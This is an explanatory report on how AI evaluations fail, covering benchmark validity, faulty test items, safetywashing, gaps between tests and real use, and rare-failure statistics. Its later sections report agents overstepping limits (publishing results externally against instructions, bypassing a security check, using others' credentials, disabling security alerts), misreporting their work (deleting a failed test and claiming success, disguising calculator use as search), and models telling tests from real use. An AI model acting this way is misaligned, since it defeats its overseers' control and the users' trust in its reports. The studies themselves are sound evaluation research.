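*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the makers of language-model benchmarks provide this evidence. It uses construct validity as an umbrella term for most of the kinds described above. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, selected 2,189 by keyword, and used a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

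About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Many benchmark makers rely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions are easiest to get. Bean and colleagues write in their recommendations that 27.0 per cent of benchmarks used it, but in their results they report that 12.3 per cent relied on it entirely and another 27.0 per cent partly. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

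Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all those the testers could have asked, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 66 to 74 per cent. A second model that scores 72 per cent may be no better. If the questions are a convenience sample, the uncertainty is larger by an amount the formula cannot estimate.

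These figures are uncertain. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. And a paper that fails to justify its benchmark may still have a good one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, despite probable contamination and the lack of any error analysis. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

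### Faults in the questions themselves

Even a well-defined benchmark can give wrong scores if its marking is faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in software, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 per cent of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

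OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. The 59.4 per cent fault rate therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, and the share would be higher if any of the unaudited problems were also faulty. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, to be broken. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company has an interest in the matter because people use such benchmarks to compare its models with its rivals' models.

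If the 82 flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 83.6 per cent. Scores that are too low might lead a company to reject a good coding assistant, or an official worried about automated hacking to underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. Nobody can tell from the total score which error is larger.

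Testers can find such faults only by looking at individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish each question, each model's answer and each mark along with the total. To show that this is practical, its researchers assembled more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions. Developers could train their models on published questions, a risk the researchers consider manageable. For tests of dangerous knowledge, an evaluator might have to show the questions only to auditors.

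### Capability, failure rate and risk

Even a perfectly marked test may not measure what a decision depends on. Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. A system's failure rate is how often it does the wrong thing in a particular kind of use. Deployment risk also depends on what happens after a failure and how bad the result is.

Two hypothetical hospitals use different programs to detect bleeds on scans. The first hospital's program misses 20 of every 1,000 bleeds, but a radiologist rereads each scan within the hour and catches 18 of them. The second hospital's program misses only 10, but nobody rereads the scans. Of every 1,000 patients with bleeds, two go untreated at the first hospital and ten at the second, so the risk is five times as high at the second hospital even though its program misses half as many bleeds.

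General-purpose models can have just as wide a gap between capability and failure rate. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and still refuse 999 of every 1,000 requests for one. As Prandi, Suriani and colleagues explain in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its setting and users make possible). AISI's network test measured a capability and did not estimate how often the model would attack a network without being asked to.

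A low score on a capability test can sometimes settle a question about risk on its own. If testers have tried hard to get a model to plan an attack and it cannot, criminals are unlikely to get much help from it. A high score does not settle the question, because the risk then depends on who can access the model, what it refuses to do and what defences are in place. Treating capability as risk leads to false alarms about models that few people can misuse. Low capability often increases the risk of accidents, since a chatbot that knows little medicine is more likely to give bad advice.

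### Risks that common benchmarks leave out

A developer can report results on hundreds of thousands of test questions without having tested for the risk that worries a regulator. Prandi and colleagues compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's code. They found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research. These are the capabilities most central to fears that people could lose control of an AI system. Five questions covered autonomy, 17 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 covered offensive cyber capabilities.

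The questions came from only six benchmarks. Major developers cite five of them in their public documents, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. Later accounts have exaggerated the finding. Caban, for example, describes it as zero coverage across "the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues mention that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo. The finding concerns the evidence that developers most often show the public.

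A language model sorted the questions. The researchers compared its labels with those of experts on a sample of 597 questions, and agreement was high, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities after correcting for chance. But a sample of that size would probably include none of the 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, so the check shows little about how well the model identifies rare topics. The zeros for oversight and self-replication are still believable, because a model answering an exam question has no opportunity to evade oversight or copy itself. The zero for AI research is weaker evidence of a gap, because the researchers had excluded coding benchmarks, which bear on that capability.

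Prandi and colleagues' totals also make some risks look better covered than they are. The researchers count 88.2 per cent of the questions as relevant to harmful manipulation, mainly because they include every question classed as a test of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Most of these questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions, where any wrong answer could count as a hallucination. Only 642 questions concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A regulator who relied on the 88.2 per cent figure would think developers had thoroughly tested for manipulation, when they had mostly tested general knowledge.

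### Safety scores that follow general capability

A related problem affects some benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models score higher on these benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

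They began with models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis, a method for summarising many related measurements, then gave the direction *PC*₁ along which the models differed most. The capability score of model *i* is its position along that direction:

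Capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the benchmark results. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

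The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Developers have used both as measures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. The comparison slightly favours the researchers' argument, because a score that combines 12 benchmarks contains less noise than any one of them and so tends to produce higher correlations. Even so, it makes sense that alignment scores would be related to capability, because people prefer answers from a model that knows more, whether or not it is safer.

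The study found that many but not all safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. Such a benchmark can still be useful. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, a good test of dangerous mistakes will correlate with capability, and its score can support the claim that a new model makes fewer of them. The score cannot by itself support the claim that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, because greater capability alone might have. It also doesn't show that overall risk fell, because a more capable model can do more harm if misused. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a low correlation with capability.

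All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current systems. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) later surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that the relationship between capability scores and resistance to safety failures is still poorly understood. Companies test safety with different attacks, numbers of attempts and methods of judging, which makes their results hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety behaviour separately instead of combining them in one safety score.

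### What benchmarks can still do

None of these researchers wants to abandon benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues note that a new training method that improves results on several benchmarks tends to improve results on new tasks too. A buyer choosing between two products may need only a correct ranking, as the previous section explained.

Benchmarks can also reveal regressions, where an update makes a system worse. If the scan program found 950 of 1,000 bleeds before an update and finds 900 of the same 1,000 afterwards, the hospital has good reason to delay installing the update. Both versions were tested on the same scans and marked in the same way, so most faults in the test, such as wrong answers or scans that don't represent the hospital's patients, affect both scores and cannot explain the difference. An unchanged total can still hide a regression, because the new version may have improved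 on common bleeds and become worse on rare ones.

Rankings become less useful as models approach the top of the scale. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them reliably. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of offensive output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of OpenAI's GPT models by 2023, yet researchers were still using it after 2024. A buyer can learn little from a saturated benchmark about which of two leading models is better, but a developer can still use it to catch an update that has made a model worse at something it used to do well.

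## Differences between the test and actual use

Even a well-made test can lack external validity, commonly because of four differences between the test and actual use. The inputs may differ, as when a hospital's scanner produces noisier images than the vendor's. The people may differ, because testers tend to know more about the task than users do. The product may run with different software and safeguards from the version tested. The test may also be much shorter than the real job, such as an hour instead of a week.

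The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. It also reports that this testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

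### New inputs: the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals met this problem before language models were widely used. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly unless doctors treat it early. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

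The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and about seven in eight of those patients did not have sepsis. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop.

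Epic disputed the findings but revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals that do this no longer have to assume that their patients resemble those of three other health systems.

Language models can also do worse on real patients' records than on exams. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 study in which models that had done well on medical licensing exams performed up to 15 per cent worse on cases from a hospital database. An exam question supplies everything needed to answer it, but a doctor often has to start with incomplete information and decide what to find out next.

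### New people: the public and medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, tested what happens when ordinary people ask chatbots for medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or to join a comparison group free to use any source.

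When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases and chose the right next step in 56 per cent. People using the same models did so in 34 per cent and 44 per cent of cases, no better than people without them. An official who saw only the 95 per cent figure would have expected the chatbots to help the public a great deal.

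In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, an August 2026 article on the website AIhub, Raman and colleagues name three differences that could explain the drop from 95 to 34 per cent. Doctors wrote the original descriptions, while members of the public may leave things out or describe them imprecisely. The models answered a single prompt in the test but had to hold a conversation with users. And the test scored the model's answer, whereas the study of users scored what the person concluded. Raman and colleagues estimated the effect of each difference by changing one at a time:

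| Conditions | Correct condition identified | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes the description and the model answers once | 95% | |
| A member of the public writes the description | 83% | 12 |
| The user and the model have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The user gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

How the 31 points are split between the first two drops depends on the order of the changes. If Raman and colleagues had introduced the conversation first, they might have attributed more or less than 19 points to it, but the total would have been the same. Better benchmarks could reproduce both differences, because testers can collect real questions and conversations, but reproducing the last difference would require studying people.

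The AIhub article treats the last 30 points as a matter of whether patients act on what the model tells them. For instance, a patient might dismiss a correct warning of appendicitis. But some participants may have believed the model and picked the wrong condition from several that it mentioned. The participants were also judging a case on paper, not their own health. The experiment therefore has an external validity problem too, since a person in pain may read the answer more carefully or less carefully than they did.

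Users chose the wrong next step 56 per cent of the time, but the models alone did so 44 per cent of the time. A test of the models without users had already shown that they were poor at deciding how urgently someone needed care. That decision may matter more to a patient's safety than naming the condition.

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions or state their conclusions more clearly, so their users may not score the same 34 per cent. But a newer model's higher exam score does not show that its users would do better.

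Professionals can also give a misleading impression of how much a system helps them. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study of health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and viewed the AI-assisted notes more favourably, but they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluation that relied on the workers' opinions would have given false reassurance about the model's value.

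### Virology questions and laboratory work

Written tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems in virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on such questions also help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety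 training but no scientific instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks, in sequence, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), but this difference was not statistically significant either. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

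The participants' records may explain why the models' high scores did not lead to more success. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the weeks, the participants who used AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

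So few participants finished that the main comparison could have missed a considerable benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. They estimate that, with the low number who did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

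Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below 1, so AI may have made success less likely. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result deserves less weight than a planned one.

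The trial is good evidence that, in the summer of 2025, models with high scores on written questions did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It does not show what models can do in 2026. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Newer systems may make fewer errors in DNA sequences or come with specialised biology tools. Users may also have become more skilled. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

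In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The 5.2 per cent might therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many would-be attackers could succeed.

### Software and safeguards around the model

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the tools, instructions and feedback loops that developers build around the model. A company may buy the model that a benchmark tested but use it in a different scaffold, which can change the results a great deal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10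 per cent. A time limit can have a similar effect, because a slightly faster agent may finish many tasks that a slower one has to abandon.

If an agent fails to break into a test network because it runs out of time, the result can be falsely reassuring about misuse, since an attacker with a larger budget may still succeed. Actual use can also be harder than the test. An agent that is otherwise very capable may fail to book a customer's train tickets because websites put pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) in its way.

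The people who receive an agent's work may also have higher standards than the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, the family of coding benchmarks that includes SWE-bench Verified. Code can pass every automatic check and still be hard for other programmers to read or maintain.

Safeguards complicate the comparison further. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models without safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. This was a sensible way to find out how much the models themselves could help, but the public might use a version that refuses some of the same questions. To estimate the risk from the released product, a regulator would have to know how often the classifiers fail and how easily people can get around them. But if the regulator tests only the protected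 product, it will not know what the model can do if someone steals it or switches off the protection.

### Longer use

Many tests of AI assistants consist of short tasks, and many safeguards check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that exposed the weakness of both. OpenAI had designed it to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

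When earlier models met a restriction, they tended to stop and return to the user, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published results outside the company after its user had told it to share them only internally. In another, it worked around a security check to look for solutions it was not supposed to see. Some of its steps looked acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which a short test could not reveal.

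OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity and restored limited access. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so they were only an approximate test of the safeguards. In its account, the company also does not say how often the original failures occurred.

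*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, measures how often related problems occur in ordinary work. Zhang examined about 8,600 real sessions in which people used coding agents, about 5,000 from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. Zhang looked for agents that weakened a review or monitoring process without permission, and for agents that exaggerated their success. One agent, for example, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had finished converting the tests.

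| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening review or monitoring | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Exaggerating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The rate of around 2 per cent for each behaviour in Zhang's summary applies only to SWE-chat. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1 per cent. The difference between the collections may matter more to a buyer than the average. A company that based its estimate on SWE-chat could expect nearly 20 severe cases per 1,000 sessions, while one that used Transluce's sessions would expect almost none. The collections had different users, tasks and models, so the data do not show which of these caused the difference. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

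A language model judged the sessions using written criteria that the researchers had refined. The researchers tried especially hard to avoid calling a session severe when it was not, so they may have missed some real cases. Even so, these rates come from people trying to get work done, so no test designer had to guess what those people would ask for.

### Trials with real users

Testing systems on the people who will use them can reduce the gap. Raman and colleagues propose doing this in stages. The makers of a medical benchmark would publish a card stating who wrote the questions, whether each question contained all the necessary information and whether the model or a person made the final decision. A hospital would compare the card with how it plans to use the model, then collect a small sample of real questions to see how much performance falls. It would run a trial with patients or staff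 only to test assumptions it could not check from conversations alone, such as whether people follow the advice.

This would save a hospital from running a large trial for every new product, but nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions. Trials are also slow enough that a developer may replace the model before the results are published. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the Oxford-led study appeared when the models it tested were nearly two years old.

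Some trials would be too dangerous to run realistically. Researchers cannot ask beginners to make a deadly virus, so they use a harmless one and have to argue that making it takes similar skills. A limited release allows more realistic conditions, but it exposes real people to whatever goes wrong. OpenAI's long-running model published its results in a post, and other people saw and used them before the company withdrew it.

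### Reading the logs

A log records what an agent received and what it did, including the tools it used and any reasoning the developer makes available. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine these logs as well as the final scores. Two coding agents may both fail a task, one because of a typing error and the other because it deleted part of a project. Both would get the same score, but a manager deciding which agent to trust with the company's code would want to know the difference.

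Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all five attempts. The logs showed that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the leading agents' performance by nearly 50 per cent. The same logs showed that in other airline tests, agents had charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount, which would probably be a serious failure in real use.

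Reading thousands of long logs by hand is impractical, so evaluators often use language models to search them, but those models also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the search is for. An evaluator looking for deleted databases can check every suspected case by hand, so she should set the search to miss as few as possible, even if it returns many harmless cases. But logs only show what happened in the test. If the simulated airline customers are more patient than real ones, even a careful reading of the logs will not show how the agent handles an angry traveller.

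### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's behaviour by giving it situations from the previous model's actual use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. The developer takes a representative sample of recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details.
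2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Other AI systems check the replies for known kinds of unwanted behaviour and search for new ones.
5. After release, the developer repeats the measurements on real conversations and compares them with the forecast.

The last step sets deployment simulation apart from most tests, because anyone with the data can later check whether the forecast was right. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the error of each forecast as a ratio:

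Error = the larger of (forecast rate ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast rate)

If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and about 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error across about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5, and it would be good enough for many decisions. For example, a minister who expected 1,000 harmful replies a day would not be badly misled if the real number were 1,500.

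Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of an unwanted behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

Before examining the real rates for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the prediction that deployment simulation would be more accurate than the simpler method of assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Their results did not support this. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of behaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed substantially, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But the developer does not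 know before release which rates will change, so it cannot choose the better method for each one.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been falsely reassuring, because the simulation underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and think engineers can correct much of this. However, their analysis suggests that the method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

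Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. An untested model acting on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model access to the project's files, earlier tool responses and other information, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to guessing.

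Replay still depends on past conversations, and people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one. The study also simulated only one reply at a time, so it could not test how a long conversation might go wrong. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were correct 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An independent auditor could use WildChat as a rough check on a developer's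 claims, but the developer would still have better evidence.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

*How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that OpenAI uses to judge whether its models behave as intended. Fixed evaluations give different models the same tasks, which makes it easier to notice when a new model is worse. But a task that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and OpenAI has found that some models heed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests.

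The company also observes models during training and real work, which can reveal mistakes that a test designer might not think of. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The company's observations depend on what its staff happen to ask for and what its monitors can detect. Safeguards also limit the evidence, because once they block an action, nobody can observe what the model would have done next.

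OpenAI uses AI agents as adversarial auditors. An auditor changes the task and its surroundings, watches how the model responds and tries again, much as a human red-teamer would. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacement records without telling the user. They can find failures that users have not yet encountered, and OpenAI turns some of these into new fixed evaluations. But an auditor that tries many variations until one causes a failure shows only that the failure is possible. To estimate how often it will happen, OpenAI has to examine records of real use.

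## Rare failures and the scale of use

OpenAI's replays of past conversations can measure behaviour as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles 100 million messages a day, behaviour that rare would occur 500 times a day. A failure can therefore be too rare for a practical test to reveal and still harm people every day.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. It gets through one test without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. By convention, testers often draw the line at 5 per cent:

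(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 3 of every 10,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
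|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. A newspaper that reported 30,000 failures a day as a forecast would raise a false alarm. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the rate were above the limit, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have revealed a failure. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit.

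A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the limit only from 30,000 failures a day to about 47,000. Finding one failure is therefore fairly similar to finding none as evidence about the failure rate, even though the two results would make very different headlines.

How good a test record needs to be depends on how much people will use the system. A hospital that puts 20 scans a night through a program will process 7,300 a year, so a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would mean about two failures a year. At the same rate, a widely used chatbot could fail 11 million times a year. The 0.03 per cent limit also covers only failures that the testers would notice. If they check only for rude answers, 10,000 clean results don't show how often the answers are wrong.

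### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs resemble actual use and that the system stays the same. Testers can easily break the first assumption without realising it. Suppose they write 100 prompts and make 100 small variations of each. If the model handles every variation of a prompt in the same way, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

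In an extreme case from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, two agents tried each task three times. On 18 tasks in a category labelled "divert", neither agent got every decision right in any attempt. A tester would probably learn little from running those tasks a hundred more times.

A shared cause can also make failures bunch up in actual use. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas human doctors make different mistakes on different days. Suppose a model fails only when users ask about a certain kind of news event, which happens one day in 100. An average of 30,000 failures a day could then mean none for 99 days and 3 million on the hundredth. Emergency services that could cope with 30,000 bad answers a day might not cope with 3 million in one day.

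The limit can be far too low if the test inputs do not represent real use. If 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails in a tenth of them, it will fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses a day, more than three times the limit. But if testers choose mostly difficult inputs and see no failures, the real failure rate may be far below the limit.

Attackers make the average failure rate less useful, because they choose their inputs and can try again. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts on a model that fails 0.03 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. An attacker who learns from each attempt will usually need fewer. Attackers can also publish a prompt that works, which may make a rare failure common within days.

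Earlier tests may not count after an update. A developer that runs 10,000 clean tests on each of 12 monthly versions can pool them into 120,000 only if it can argue that the versions behave alike. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, still finds it useful to calculate the limit as if nothing had changed. If a company's claim goes beyond its evidence even under that generous assumption, the claim is too optimistic.

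### Doing the same task three times

Many AI agents fail often enough that testers can detect it with far fewer than 10,000 tests. Their users want to know whether an agent that did a job today will do it again tomorrow. If an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave over repeated attempts. They wrote 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, based on more than 10 million user requests. Each task came with messy, sometimes contradictory files. In November 2026 they ran 12 models in up to five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each setting, totaling 53,100 attempts.

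On average, the agents passed 44.4 per cent of single attempts. They passed at least one of three attempts 61.2 per cent of the time and all three 28.2 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how far the attempts were from independent:

| GPT-6 Astra | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Passes at least one of three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
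| Passes all three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra passed about half the tasks on all three attempts and failed about a quarter on all three. If the attempts were independent, it would have passed all three half as often and failed all three far less often. A user may find this easier to live with than random failure, because she can learn which tasks to do herself. But retrying a failed task will help her less than the 62.5 per cent pass rate suggests.

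Dependence between attempts at the same task also reduces what the tester learns. Astra's three measured rates imply a correlation of about 0.63 between two such attempts. Under the standard formula for clustered samples, 300 attempts spread over 100 tasks therefore give as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.63), or about 133, attempts at separate tasks. A tester who wants to know how Astra will do on new work would learn more by writing new tasks than by repeating old ones.

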